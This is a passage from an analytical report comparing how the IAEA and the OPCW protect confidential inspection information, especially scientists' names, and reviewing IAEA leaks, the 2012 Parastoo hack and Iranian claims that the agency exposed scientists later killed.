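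The legal case is stronger for some of these requests than for others. Iran has a strong case on publication, because its safeguards agreement requires the consent of the states directly concerned. Iran quoted a supplementary arrangement that allows the agency to publish a list of facilities and the types and amounts of nuclear material, with amounts given in "effective kilograms", a weighted unit. But the agency's reports gave quantities in grams and described the construction and operation of plants.

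That clause does not limit what the Board may read. The test for the Board is whether the information is necessary, and even a few grams of undeclared material can matter a great deal. Iran has a stronger argument about other governments. The agreement permits disclosure to the Board but otherwise bars the agency from communicating safeguards information to "any State", so the agency needs a further justification for posting detailed reports to every member. The Security Council is a different case, and Iran accepted in the letter that the agency had to give the Council regular updates on the 2015 nuclear deal.

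Few of the requests would do much for someone like the chemist. Limiting distribution of the reports to the Board would cut the number of governments receiving them from about 170 to 35, but some of those 35 would still have very large intelligence services. Leaving unnecessary detail out of the reports would help her most. Iran listed "persons" among the things that national security protects, but none of its thirteen requests deals specifically with scientists' names. A dispute commission would let an aggrieved state complain to a body other than the Secretariat it was accusing, but unless individuals could also use it, the chemist would still depend on her government to bring the case.

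The regime looked much the same four years later. In an August 2025 report, the IAEA still described it as the one the Board had approved in 1997, and the report's pages on information protection mention no dispute commission. Those pages give member states a regular account of security measures, including how the agency defends its computers. This comes close to one of Iran's requests, although the Board had asked for periodic reports as early as May 1997. The pages give no figure for breaches of confidentiality and do not explain how the agency handles complaints.

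### The case for fuller reports

Heinonen thought the IAEA was telling governments and the public too little. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sets out his argument. He accepted that the IAEA must protect confidential information, but complained that the yearly *Safeguards Implementation Report* no longer let readers check whether inspections supported the agency's conclusions.

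He compared the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015. The report for 2000 measured inspections against two goals. The quantity goal required enough checks to conclude that nobody had diverted a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The timeliness goal required checks often enough to rule out a sudden diversion. At the 276 facilities with material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation, inspectors fully met the quantity goal in 88 per cent of cases and partly met it in another 7 per cent.

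The report for 2010 combined the two goals into a single count of facilities where inspectors had met their objectives, and no longer gave separate figures for the most sensitive material. By 2015, the report had dropped that count too. It still listed inspections, visits and days of work, and included more financial information, but readers could not tell whether the work had achieved its purpose.

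Heinonen acknowledged that the change came partly from a new method. The agency had moved from uniform criteria for every facility to approaches designed for each state, so the old percentages fitted less well. But he pointed out that the new guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, and he saw no reason to leave the results out.

Heinonen's argument does not really answer Iran's, because he was writing about a yearly report on the agency's performance across the world, while Iran objected mainly to detailed reports on a single country. The agency could publish more about how well its inspections work and less about the layout of a particular plant. Neither kind of report normally needs to include a scientist's name. An exception would be if the Board had to decide whether a particular person's work was part of a hidden programme. Even then, the Secretariat could describe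 the person's role in the report and give the name only to those who could justify a request for it.

The report for 2000 suggests that a compromise is possible. It analysed each failure to meet an inspection goal without disclosing the facility or the country. This works well for the 182 power reactors it covered, but less well for the four reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at three of them, so anyone who knew where the plants were could narrow the shortfall to one of four sites. In 2010, one of the report's categories contained a single enrichment plant, so any success rate for that category would have been that plant's result, even if the report didn't name it.

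## How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects confidential information

The OPCW publishes most of its confidentiality rules, including who must approve a photocopy, whereas outsiders know the IAEA's rules mostly second-hand. We can therefore trace how the OPCW's system would handle a single document. Suppose inspectors at a chemical plant find a shift log that does not match the production records. To explain the mismatch, the plant manager shows them a list of the 40 chemists allowed to work in the unit, with their job titles and training. The inspectors ask for a copy to take to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, and the government official accompanying them agrees.

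Two texts govern how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handles confidential information. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex sets the main duties in 23 paragraphs. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, which member states adopted in 1997 and amended in 2005 and 2017, expands them into about 60 pages of procedure. The Director-General sets the remaining details, such as standards for locks and filing cabinets, in directives to staff.

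### Whether the list is confidential

The government official can declare the list confidential during the inspection, with immediate effect, or the government can designate it as confidential beforehand in the facility agreement. The policy suggests factors that a government might consider but doesn't oblige it to give reasons. The main restriction is that a government may not use the designation to hide a violation of the Convention.

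If the government has not designated the information as confidential, the Director-General must judge whether disclosing it could damage the state or the working of the Convention, which is the Annex's test. The policy adds other factors, including harm to the chemists themselves.

Under the policy, the Director-General must also consider whether disclosure would give some person, company or state a particular advantage, and this factor may help the chemists more. A list of people who can run a certain kind of reactor is obviously valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a competitor looking for staff. The Director-General can recognise that value without having to predict that any of the 40 will be harmed.

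The list seems to meet the Annex's test for confidentiality, because plants will stop showing staff lists to inspectors if the lists leak, and verification will suffer. A Director-General who read the Annex strictly might still conclude that disclosure would hurt only the chemists, and that the list therefore fails the test. Even then, the list would not become public, because the policy also protects unclassified information from release. OPCW (2008) guidance for national officials describes strict control of such material as standard practice. Melono (2024), then Deputy Director-General of the OPCW, announced in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* that the organisation now marks all of it "OPCW Official". The decision on confidentiality therefore affects how carefully people inside the organisation handle the list more than whether it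 is published.

### Which class it belongs to

Confidential information falls into one of three classes, depending on the damage that unauthorised disclosure would do, and the OPCW's policy adds examples.

| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Disclosure would be prejudicial to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, a commercial or governmental body, or a national of a member state | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
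| OPCW Protected | Disclosure may cause substantial damage to any of these | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes, inspection plans and travel arrangements |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Disclosure would cause serious damage to the Convention or its aims or, "from the point of view of national security or commercial secrecy", to the same interests | Samples and their analysis, process diagrams, detailed customer lists |

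The definition of OPCW Protected, the middle class, fits information about chemists better than that of OPCW Highly Protected, the top class. Information qualifies as OPCW Protected if its disclosure *may* cause substantial damage to a national's interests, and a list that could help a kidnapper find a chemist clearly meets that test. For OPCW Highly Protected, a national's interests count only from the point of view of national security or commercial secrecy. On a literal reading, danger to a chemist's life is not in itself a reason for the highest class. A government could easily argue that national security is at stake if the chemists work at a military site, but would find that harder to argue if they work at a pesticide factory.

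In practice the government does not need to persuade anyone that its classification is right, because it has the authority to choose the classification of whatever it supplies. The tests constrain the Secretariat more, for instance when an analyst has to decide how to mark a memo about the plant.

None of the policy's three classes is for personnel data, and no other part of the policy creates such a class. The closest example is the middle class's coverage of travel arrangements, which protects inspectors rather than the people they inspect.

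If the plant official hands over the list without stating its classification, every inspector who sees it must treat it as Highly Protected unless the state specifies something else. An unmarked document that a government sends to The Hague gets weaker protection, since the Director-General gives it a provisional classification and promptly asks the government to confirm it. The stronger rule therefore applies during inspections, where names are most likely to be disclosed by accident. The rule was probably meant to protect process secrets, but it also protects the chemists.

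If the list is instead hanging on a wall, unrelated to the inspection, and an inspector happens to photograph it, the ban on recording incidental information applies. Under the policy, inspectors may not share the image, even within their own team, and must return it to the state or destroy it under the state's supervision. The policy also presumes that anything not listed and copied for the state is irrelevant to the inspection. If the photograph reaches The Hague by mistake, the Secretariat must classify it as Highly Protected unless the state specifies otherwise.

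Once the list is classified, it keeps that classification indefinitely unless the government has set a time limit. The OPCW needs the government's written consent to lower or remove the classification, but the government can have it changed on request. The Director-General may discuss the consequences with the government first, but under the policy the OPCW will carry out the request. A chemist who has quarrelled with the government or fled the country would have no say in the change and no right to be told about it.

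A document that takes information from the list, even a single name, must normally be classified at least as highly as the list. It may need a higher classification because, according to the policy, combined information can be more sensitive than any of its sources. This is especially true of information about people. A chemist's name, a training record and a shift log may each be fairly harmless, but together they can show what a particular chemist knows how to make.

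The analyst could also put the names in a confidential annex, or mark each paragraph with its own classification, so that colleagues could later share the rest of the memo. The policy offers both methods to make documents easier to share, but does not require either for names.

### Who may read it in The Hague

Under the policy, rank does not entitle anyone at the OPCW to read the list. The Annex requires every job in the Secretariat to have a formal description that specifies what confidential information, if any, the job needs. Only certain senior executives may grant access to the staff they supervise, and the Director-General decides in cases of doubt. For the two higher classes of information, these executives must relate the access to the employee's particular duties. For Highly Protected information, they must also set out in writing, case by case, what the employee may see.

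The Secretariat must notify a country at least 30 days before an employee gets clearance to see confidential information about that country. It also keeps a register of staff who regularly need such access. For inspectors, the earlier notice of their proposed designation meets the requirement, so the country receives no second notice. The rule on clearances gives the country no veto, but 30 days is long enough for it to protest.

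This notice helps protect information about other people but creates a risk for the Secretariat's own staff. It gives each government a list of the employees who will handle its files, and those are the people its intelligence service would most like to approach.

Inside headquarters, the Secretariat must record who has had access to the list and when. For Highly Protected information, it must also keep track of who has it now. A login procedure on the computer network is meant to stop anyone from opening a file in a colleague's name. The policy also requires regular audits of the records. Staff may copy a Highly Protected document only under a standing order or with the registered consent of an authorised senior employee who is not the one making the copy. The Secretariat numbers the copies and records who receives them. Surplus copies go back to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them.

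These controls protect engineering drawings better than names. Stealing a process diagram requires taking it or getting a good photograph of it, but an authorised reader could memorise three of the 40 names in one reading and leave every numbered copy in place. After a leak, the log would narrow the search by showing who had opened the file, but not which reader had disclosed the names.

Where effective verification allows, the Secretariat must also use a coding system to hide which plant a file concerns. The policy requires this only for facilities, though the system could in principle extend to people.

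If the list had stayed at the plant, most of these procedures would not have applied. According to the policy, the most sensitive documents may remain on site in most inspections, and the Secretariat does not classify papers it never receives. Inspectors must still give the list the highest protection while they use it. Far fewer people would have seen the names, but headquarters would have had no log to consult if the names later appeared elsewhere.

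When one member state demands a challenge inspection of another, it may ask to send an observer. If the inspected state grants the observer access to the plant, the observer may see some confidential information, possibly including the list. The chemists might worry about this visitor most, since the observer represents the government that suspects their employer. The observer's government becomes responsible for protecting whatever the observer learns, and must make sure that its own law provides penalties for a breach.

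### Secrecy agreements

Under the Annex published by the OPCW, every employee of the Secretariat signs an individual secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. Managers must also consider each employee's record on confidentiality in performance reviews, so carelessness with the list could harm an employee's career even if nothing leaks.

A former inspector still may not publish the names after the five-year limit, because the Annex's separate duty of secrecy has no time limit. But the expiry could weaken enforcement. Under the policy, the Director-General is to review the signed agreement for possible use in legal action in a serious case, and an expired agreement is likely to be less useful in court. A chemist who was 30 at the time of the inspection could still be working in the same field two decades later.

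### Sending the list to governments

OPCW rules distinguish dissemination from release. Dissemination is authorised sharing within the organisation and with member governments, including people and bodies that deal with the Convention in those states. Release is approved disclosure to anyone else.

Other governments have no general right to the list, because it is an inspection document and not part of a declaration. If a government asks for it while trying to resolve a suspicion about the plant, the Director-General, or one senior official with delegated authority, must generally confirm that the government needs it. The state that the list concerns must also agree.

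Once release is agreed, handing over a confidential document can take several steps. Under the OPCW's 2008 guidance, the Secretariat faxes the government's mission to say that "a document" is ready, omitting the title if that is also confidential. A representative then makes an appointment to collect it in a designated room, where two staff members check the representative's OPCW identity card. Normally only a state's permanent representative or an alternate may collect documents, and anyone else needs a letter of authorisation in advance. The guidance asks governments not to send classified information to the Secretariat by email, post, courier or ordinary fax. Each state gets only one copy of each confidential paper submitted to an official meeting.

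An electronic system has replaced part of this routine. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 69 member states had registered for it by 21 April 2026, with 137 active users between them. By then, governments had submitted 72 annual declarations on past activities for 2025, 42 of them through the system. It is meant largely to save time, because diplomatic pouches are slow and can delay both declarations and the planning of inspections. Amended terms (OPCW, 2025) widened the range of classified documents that the OPCW can send to governments through the system and opened it to more users.

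The OPCW system has far fewer accounts than the 1,000 or more that Iran attributed to the IAEA's GovAtom website. This comparison somewhat overstates how tightly the OPCW limits access, because only about a third of its members have joined the system. The number of accounts also does not show how many officials read a document after their government downloads it.

Once the OPCW shares confidential information with a government, it has to rely on that government to protect it. Under the policy, each state should protect the information at least as well as its own secrets of comparable sensitivity and explain on request how it does so. Under the policy's interpretation, this explanation includes the names of the people who received the information, although the Annex mentions only "details on the handling". Those names would be very useful to someone investigating a leak, but collecting them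 creates another sensitive list, of the officials in each country who work on chemical weapons.

### Releasing it to outsiders

The rules for public release are much stricter than those for dissemination. The Director-General may publish only general information about the Convention that does not relate specifically to any state, certain facts about the organisation, and unclassified information that the state concerned has agreed to make public. The list of chemists can therefore be published only if their government declassifies it and agrees to its publication.

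A more limited release is possible when, for example, the OPCW refers a suspected violation to the UN Security Council. If the chemists' government does not consent, the Convention's Executive Council or the conference of member states must decide whether to release the information. The government may not withhold consent to escape its obligations. The Director-General drafts a proposal and, where applicable, must first put the information into a less sensitive form that leaves out anything irrelevant to the purpose. The proposal can set conditions, such as returning the document after a fixed period or showing it only on a screen during a meeting.

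Under these rules, the Director-General could tell the Security Council that 40 chemists had suitable training without naming them. If a name mattered, the Council's members could view it on a screen without receiving a copy, though they could easily write it down.

### When names from the list appear in a newspaper

The policy's definition of a breach of confidentiality includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, whatever the intention or consequences. If someone leaks the list and a newspaper prints three names from it, the leak is a breach even if the three chemists suffer no harm. An employee who leaves the list on a desk overnight may also have broken the rules, even if nobody reads it, because mishandling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is itself a violation.

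The chemists' government would normally start the process with a letter to the Director-General. The letter should, if possible, describe the information, when and where it leaked, and the damage the leak has done or might do. The Director-General must investigate but can stop after a preliminary review if there is no prima facie case, meaning that the evidence, even if true, would not be enough to support a finding of a violation. The newspaper might have found the names on the company's website, so the government would need to give some reason in its letter to think they were leaked.

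If there is a case and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General informs the Executive Council and continues the investigation. The investigator can study the access logs, interview staff in confidence and ask governments how they handled their copies. The policy also allows consultation with companies and other private entities, but only those a government nominates. The plant's owner might be consulted this way, but the three chemists would probably have to rely on the owner or the government to speak for them.

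Before the investigation ends, the OPCW may take a suspected employee off certain duties, block their access to files, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. The Director-General may also propose immediate action to protect "all legitimate interests" that the leak might harm. This phrase is broad enough to include the safety of the people on the list, but the policy's only examples are the interests of states and the organisation.

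The first days are likely to matter most for the chemists, and the procedure has a serious gap during that time. The Director-General must immediately tell the states and staff involved, in writing, that an investigation has begun, but the policy doesn't require anyone to warn the people whose names have leaked. The three named in the newspaper may find out for themselves, but the other 37 would not know that the list had leaked unless their government told them.

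If an investigation is still open after three months, a progress report is required. When the investigation ends, the Director-General writes two versions of the findings. The full version gives the detailed facts and goes to those directly involved, including the accused employee and the government that complained. The second version omits confidential material and irrelevant private details about staff. Any member state can request it, and a summary appears in the Director-General's annual report on confidentiality. The chemists' names should therefore not reach other governments through the second version, but the policy does not require the investigator to keep them out of the full version.

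### Sanctions and immunity

The working group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW noted that credible and reliable sanctions would be important after any serious breach. The OPCW has the usual powers of an employer over serving staff. The Director-General weighs how serious the breach was and how far the individual was responsible, including whether the leak was deliberate and whether anyone profited from it.

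The OPCW has fewer ways to punish people who have left. The Director-General may send a written censure, bar the person from working at the OPCW again, or take away financial entitlements such as those connected with its Provident Fund. Losing savings might deter someone who still has money in the fund, but a ban on future employment would do little to deter a retired inspector who has no plans to return.

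Criminal prosecution is the more serious threat, but the Director-General must first waive the employee's immunity, which the Annex permits for serious breaches. The OPCW's policy also requires that the investigation has established individual responsibility and that someone has suffered damage as a result of the breach. The damage condition could be hard to meet if the leaked information is a list of chemists' names. If a hostile intelligence service has the list but has not yet approached anyone on it, the employee's lawyer can argue that no damage has occurred. The chemists' government could reply that fear, relocation and the cost of guards already count as damage.

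A waiver also only allows a prosecution. A country with jurisdiction still has to bring the case, and it needs a law that covers the offence. Under the policy, member states are to take the measures that would make this possible, but they decide whether their own jurisdiction applies. The employee may have a right to appeal against the waiver. If the employee has moved to a country outside the Convention, the Director-General can seek authority from the Executive Council or the conference to encourage that country to act.

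If the leak came from a member government, the Director-General cannot discipline anyone. The government must help resolve the matter and take appropriate legal action, which may mean prosecuting its own officials. The Director-General can ask the Executive Council to take further action, and a dispute may go to the Confidentiality Commission.

### The Confidentiality Commission

The commission has 20 members, four from each of the Convention's five regional groups. They serve initial terms of two years, in a personal capacity rather than as their governments' delegates. Under the policy, they should have experience in fields such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry, military security and international law. They may not take direction from the Secretariat or hold any other office in the OPCW.

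The commission first seeks a settlement that both sides can accept, and it may set up a smaller committee, normally of five members, to mediate. If this fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. The policy provides for binding arbitration only when two states have agreed to it as a condition of bringing their dispute. A government that accuses the OPCW itself of leaking the list of chemists can therefore expect a mediated settlement or recommendations, but no enforceable ruling.

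The commission appears never to have heard a real case. At its 26th meeting, in May 2024, Melono told members that they would practise conciliation and arbitration on an invented dispute. Staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which agreed in 1998 to act as the commission's registry, would help with the exercise for the first time. Throughout, she spoke of disputes as something that might arise. Her remarks don't prove that there has never been a case, but the commission must report the number and outcome of its cases to the conference every year, so any case would appear in those reports.

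Leaks about the OPCW's inquiry into an attack at Douma, in Syria, by contrast, did lead to an investigation by the Director-General. The commission's lack of cases could mean that governments have been satisfied with such investigations. It could equally mean that they preferred to complain in private, or saw little point in going to a panel that cannot bind the organisation. Iran asked the IAEA for a similar commission in 2021. On this record, the commission would have given Iran an independent hearing but not much power over the agency.

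### Names in annual declarations

The list is fairly safe while it remains an inspection document. It becomes less safe if the government attaches it to the plant's annual declaration, perhaps to show who is responsible for each unit. The Annex requires the OPCW to provide declarations routinely to member states, so that each can be assured that the others comply. The policy describes this as an "unquestionable need to know" for every state.

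A government can classify its declaration as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. The choice affects how people must store, copy and carry the declaration, but not which states may have it. The policy expressly bars governments from blocking information that the Convention requires the OPCW to share. The OPCW makes copies when states request them, so not every government will necessarily receive one, but any of the more than 190 member governments could ask. For the two higher classes, the Secretariat should keep a record of the copies and who received them.

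According to the OPCW's 2026 update, the Secretariat used its electronic system to send "redacted declarations" twice to 35 member states during 2025. It did not explain what it had removed. Removing names would make sense, since a government seldom needs them to judge whether another country's chemical production is in order. But the redactions might equally have covered production figures or trade secrets, and the Annex's requirement that the OPCW supply declarations doesn't mention redaction. A government that wants to protect its chemists should therefore leave their names out of its declaration rather than rely on redaction.

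### Who bears the loss

The Annex exempts the OPCW from liability for any breach of confidentiality by members of the Secretariat. If an employee leaks the list and a chemist has to leave her job and move house, she cannot expect the OPCW to compensate her. The exemption presumably protects member states, which fund the OPCW, from having to pay for its employees' misconduct. It also removes a financial reason for the organisation to be careful.

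She could try to sue the employee, but immunity may block the suit unless the Director-General waives it, and few inspectors could afford to pay large damages. Her remaining option is to seek compensation under her own country's law.

Information about the Secretariat's own employees is expressly exempt from public release on privacy grounds, but there is no equivalent exemption for nationals of the inspected state.

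The difference would matter if the chemists' government declassified the list and asked the OPCW to publish it, perhaps to embarrass an opposition group that some of the chemists had joined. The Director-General *may* publish unclassified information at a state's request and so could presumably refuse, but the policy gives the chemists' safety no special weight in that decision. An exemption for people in inspected programmes, like the one for staff, could be added to the policy in one sentence. Governments may well resist it, because it would take away some of their control over their own information. Any member state or the Director-General can propose such an amendment, but the conference of member states has to approve it.

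## Leaks from the IAEA and the claim that they exposed Iranian scientists

Confidential information, mostly about buildings and uranium, has leaked from the IAEA repeatedly since at least 2003. In 2012, however, hackers published the contact details of experts who worked with the agency, and in June 2025 Iranian media accused the agency of giving Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. Unlike the leaks, this accusation is not well documented, but it would be easier to dismiss if the agency had a better record of keeping its documents confidential.

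### Board reports in the press

Journalists often get the Director General's reports on Iran the same day governments do. Newspapers seldom disclose who gave them a copy, but in November 2003 a Western diplomat in Vienna supplied the 30-page report that the Los Angeles Times covered in *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*.

The leaks and complaints have continued since. In December 2020, Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that yet another report on Iran had reached the media as soon as the Board received it, according to Press TV (2020), an Iranian state broadcaster. Iran suggested that if neither the Secretariat nor the member governments were to blame, the fault might lie with the IAEA's GovAtom website. IRNA, Iran's state news agency, repeated the complaint about Western media in *IAEA burning opportunity to solve remaining issues with Iran* (2022).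 According to Fortune (2025), the Associated Press (AP) saw a 22-page report on 31 May 2025, the day the IAEA circulated it. The AP obtained another report in November 2026.

When Iran complained in September 2005, it asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attack on its nuclear facilities, as it recalled in the letter that the IAEA circulated in 2021. The fear was reasonable, because Israel and the United States attacked those facilities in 2025 and 2026. But press leaks probably gave the attackers little help, because both countries belong to the IAEA and receive the reports anyway.

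One leak probably did less harm than its timing suggests. On 27 February 2026, the IAEA sent its members a confidential report that described Isfahan as a place of interest because of a new enrichment plant and the near-bomb-grade uranium once stored there. The Algemeiner's *IAEA Report Says Iran Must Allow Inspections, Points at Isfahan* (2026), written partly by Reuters, described the contents the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Both countries could have read the report without Reuters, and a military operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to plan.

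Press accounts of these reports focus on sites, uranium stocks and access rather than on individuals. But a scientist's name did become public in December 2011, apparently through diplomats. The AP reported that Iran had identified a man named Hashemitabar to the IAEA as working in its nuclear programme, but would not let the agency's experts question him. The story described him as head of the detonation group in Iran's defence ministry. He died in the war of June 2025. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, a study by the Washington-based Institute for Science and International Security, mentions the AP story in its entry on him. His case is the closest known link between a confidential exchange with the IAEA and a scientist who was later killed, but the link is weak because more than thirteen years separate the story from his death and the United States publicly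 imposed sanctions on him in between.

Another press leak came in August 2015, when the AP published what it described as a draft of a confidential arrangement for inspecting Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected past work on explosives for nuclear weapons. Under the draft, Iran would collect samples there itself. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, replied that such coverage misrepresented the agency's work and that he had a legal duty to keep the arrangement confidential. The argument that followed was about whether the inspection would be rigorous enough, not about anyone's identity.

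### The Parastoo intrusion

In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo, Farsi for "swallow", posted data from an IAEA server online. The data included contact details for more than 100 scientists who worked with the agency, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012).

The IAEA confirmed the theft. According to the AP's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012), its spokeswoman said that the data came from an old server that the agency had shut down some time earlier, and that its experts had been trying to remove any "possible vulnerability" in it even before the intrusion. *IAEA Hacking* (2012), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, pointed out that nobody had wiped the server.

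The hackers told the people on the list to sign a petition for an open IAEA investigation of Dimona, the site at the centre of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons programme, and vaguely threatened those who refused. *Hacking the IAEA*, an article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, reported that the group also threatened to publish personal information unless the agency investigated. The group assured the IAEA that its critical information was safe with them, but said they could not guarantee this after another "motorbike & magnetbomb" attack, apparently a reference to the way assassins had killed Iranian scientists.

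Amano called the publication "deeply regrettable", but was confident that the hackers had taken nothing sensitive about inspections. He said the intrusion had happened several months earlier. The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information* reports that the group then announced it was posting more data to prove it could reach highly sensitive information, and that the agency declined to comment.

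This is the only leak discussed here in which the IAEA has confirmed losing a list of people. They were experts who helped the agency, rather than employees of an inspected programme. The list showed who worked with the IAEA, which made these people worth threatening, even though many of their email addresses were probably already on university websites. The agency could easily have prevented the theft by erasing the server, which it no longer needed.

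### Confidential documents in Iranian hands

Iran has complained for two decades that the IAEA leaks its secrets, but the IAEA says that Iran has obtained the agency's own.

Norman and Rasmussen (2022) first reported the story in the Wall Street Journal, in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*. Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, which they said came through "intelligence methods". The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. As a member of the agency, Iran could already read Board reports about itself, so these were probably internal papers.

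The newspaper's evidence came from an interested party. Ynetnews reported that the previously unpublished documents were part of an archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018. A few days later, according to an Agence France-Presse story on SpaceWar, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, publicly accused Iran of stealing classified documents from the agency to evade the agency's investigations.

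The IAEA itself made a similar charge in its report of 31 May 2025. The agency claimed "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed its highly confidential documents, according to *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, told reporters on 9 June that this dated back "a few years". A journalist asked whether the documents were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed to the agency. Grossi said they were not, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments.

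*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says that the documents included questions inspectors intended to ask, and that the IAEA did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents.

Iran replied in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the accusation was slanderous and that the agency had offered no proof. Iran promised to keep the matter on its agenda until the agency withdrew the accusation.

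The agency's finding makes the newspaper's story more plausible but does not confirm it. When Grossi spoke of a few years ago, he almost certainly did not mean 2004, so Iran may have obtained documents more than once.

None of these accounts mentions a list of names, but planned questions can also show a government which of its employees might have talked.

### The accusation of June 2025

The claim about scientists' names came out during an Iranian publicity campaign over stolen Israeli documents. On 7 June 2025, Iranian media reported that the country's intelligence services had obtained a secret archive on Israel's nuclear programme. The next day, the intelligence minister, Esmaeil Khatib, promised to publish it.

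On 10 June, the Iranian news agency Fars quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source as saying that the IAEA had secretly passed Tehran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. Fars also reported that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Russia's state news agency, TASS, repeated both claims in *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. Neither the TASS article nor the Israeli coverage of the Fars report identifies any of these scientists or gives a date for the alleged disclosure.

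Fars must have meant earlier killings, because Israel did not attack Iran until 13 June. The Institute for Science and International Security attributes six such killings to Israel, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and in 2020. Citing the Fars report to explain the deaths in the war extends its claim to people who were still alive when it appeared.

Iran was more cautious in its formal letters to the agency. It wrote the February 2021 letter a few months after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the Institute describes as the leader of Iran's nuclear weapons programme, but did not claim that leaks had led to his death or anyone else's. In its reply of 3 June 2025, Iran accused Israel of assassinating its scientists and objected that the IAEA relied on Israeli information. A week later, Fars reported that information had gone from the agency to Israel.

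Grossi's comments at the time do not settle the question. On 9 June, he told reporters that the agency had received no official communication about the stolen Israeli documents. He thought they referred to Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the IAEA inspects, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. He said this a day before the Fars report, so he was not responding to it. He has also defended the agency's use of the archive that Israel took in 2018, saying that the IAEA checked the documents independently, which addresses Iran's complaint about Israeli evidence but not the claim about names.

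### What Iran published

The documents that Iran released that week did not support the claim. According to The Jerusalem Post, some were public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, or letters and emails in which he arranged routine consultations with Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's representative to the IAEA. Others were personal emails in which Zafary-Odiz promoted Israel's positions, as diplomats ordinarily do. The newspaper saw nothing showing that Grossi had abandoned his neutrality.

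Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* mainly describes Zafary-Odiz's academic correspondence. One document was apparently a planning memo for a November 2020 university panel. In the emails, she worried about sitting on a panel where someone else would discuss Israel's nuclear programme while she ignored it.

Two Israeli outlets, Ynetnews and The Jerusalem Post, describe somewhat different documents, perhaps because Iran released the papers in stages. Ynetnews thought that the material published by then did not deal directly with Grossi, while The Jerusalem Post described his correspondence. Neither outlet mentions a list of Iranian scientists or a message passing on their names. Fars had good reason to draw attention to such a document if Iran had released one.

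Iran showed much more in September 2025, in a television programme about the stolen files. Khatib claimed that Iran had identified 189 Israeli scientists and senior officials, and the programme displayed names and identity cards of people it said worked in Israel's nuclear programme. Iran International's *Iran says it obtained secret files on Israel's nuclear program* (2025) reports that it also included private photographs of Grossi with his family, which Iran said came from Israeli intelligence. AFP reported on SpaceWar that it could not verify the claims. If the names were genuine, Iran had exposed Israeli nuclear workers in the way it accused the IAEA of exposing Iranians.

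The photographs complicate the accusation against Grossi, because Iran's intelligence ministry presented them as proof that Israel spies on everyone, including the head of the IAEA. If so, Israel could have stolen names from the agency without anyone there cooperating. That would be a serious security failure, but different from the offence Fars reported.

### The scientists killed in June 2025

Three days after the Fars report, Israel attacked Iran, starting the 12-Day War. The Israeli military published the names of 11 men it had killed, calling them senior scientists in Iran's nuclear project. The Institute for Science and International Security added eight people whom Iranian media had reported dead, for a total of 19, and noted that many family members also died. Iran International reported that hundreds of Iranian military personnel were killed in the war.

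The figure of 19 includes people who were not known to be weapons scientists. The Institute linked all eleven on the Israeli list to SPND, a defence research organisation that it regards as the successor to Iran's earlier weapons programme, but found no evidence linking the other eight to SPND. One of the eight was Tahereh Taheri, a chemical engineer who was married to Hashemitabar and apparently died in the attack on him. Another was an AI researcher who may have died only because a building opposite his home exploded. The Institute could not identify a third, whom some reports described as an engineer and others apparently confused with a scholar of international relations.

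The total may count one man twice, because "Ali Bekai Karimi", one of the eight, looks very much like another spelling of Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, who is on the Israeli list.

### How Israel could have known their names

Several of the eleven were public figures, and governments or newspapers had already linked others to weapons work. The table draws on the Institute's profiles. The "stolen archive" is the one Israel took in 2018, and Majid Shahriari was a nuclear scientist killed in 2010.

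| Scientist | Sanctions mentioned | Other traces before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | UN 2007, US 2012 | Former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation and member of parliament; stolen archive |
| Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi | US 2019 | President of Islamic Azad University; stolen archive |
| Mansour Asgari | US 2019 | Physics professor; recorded at a weapons programme meeting in 2000 |
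| Akbar Motalebizadeh | US 2019 | University lecturer; stolen archive |
| Saeed Borji | US 2019 | University lecturer; co-wrote a paper with Motalebizadeh |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | US 2019 | Press reports in 2011 and 2012 |
| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | US May 2025 | University lecturer; German press report in 2012 |
| Seyed Amir Hossein Feghhi | None | Professor and deputy head of the atomic energy organisation; papers with Shahriari |
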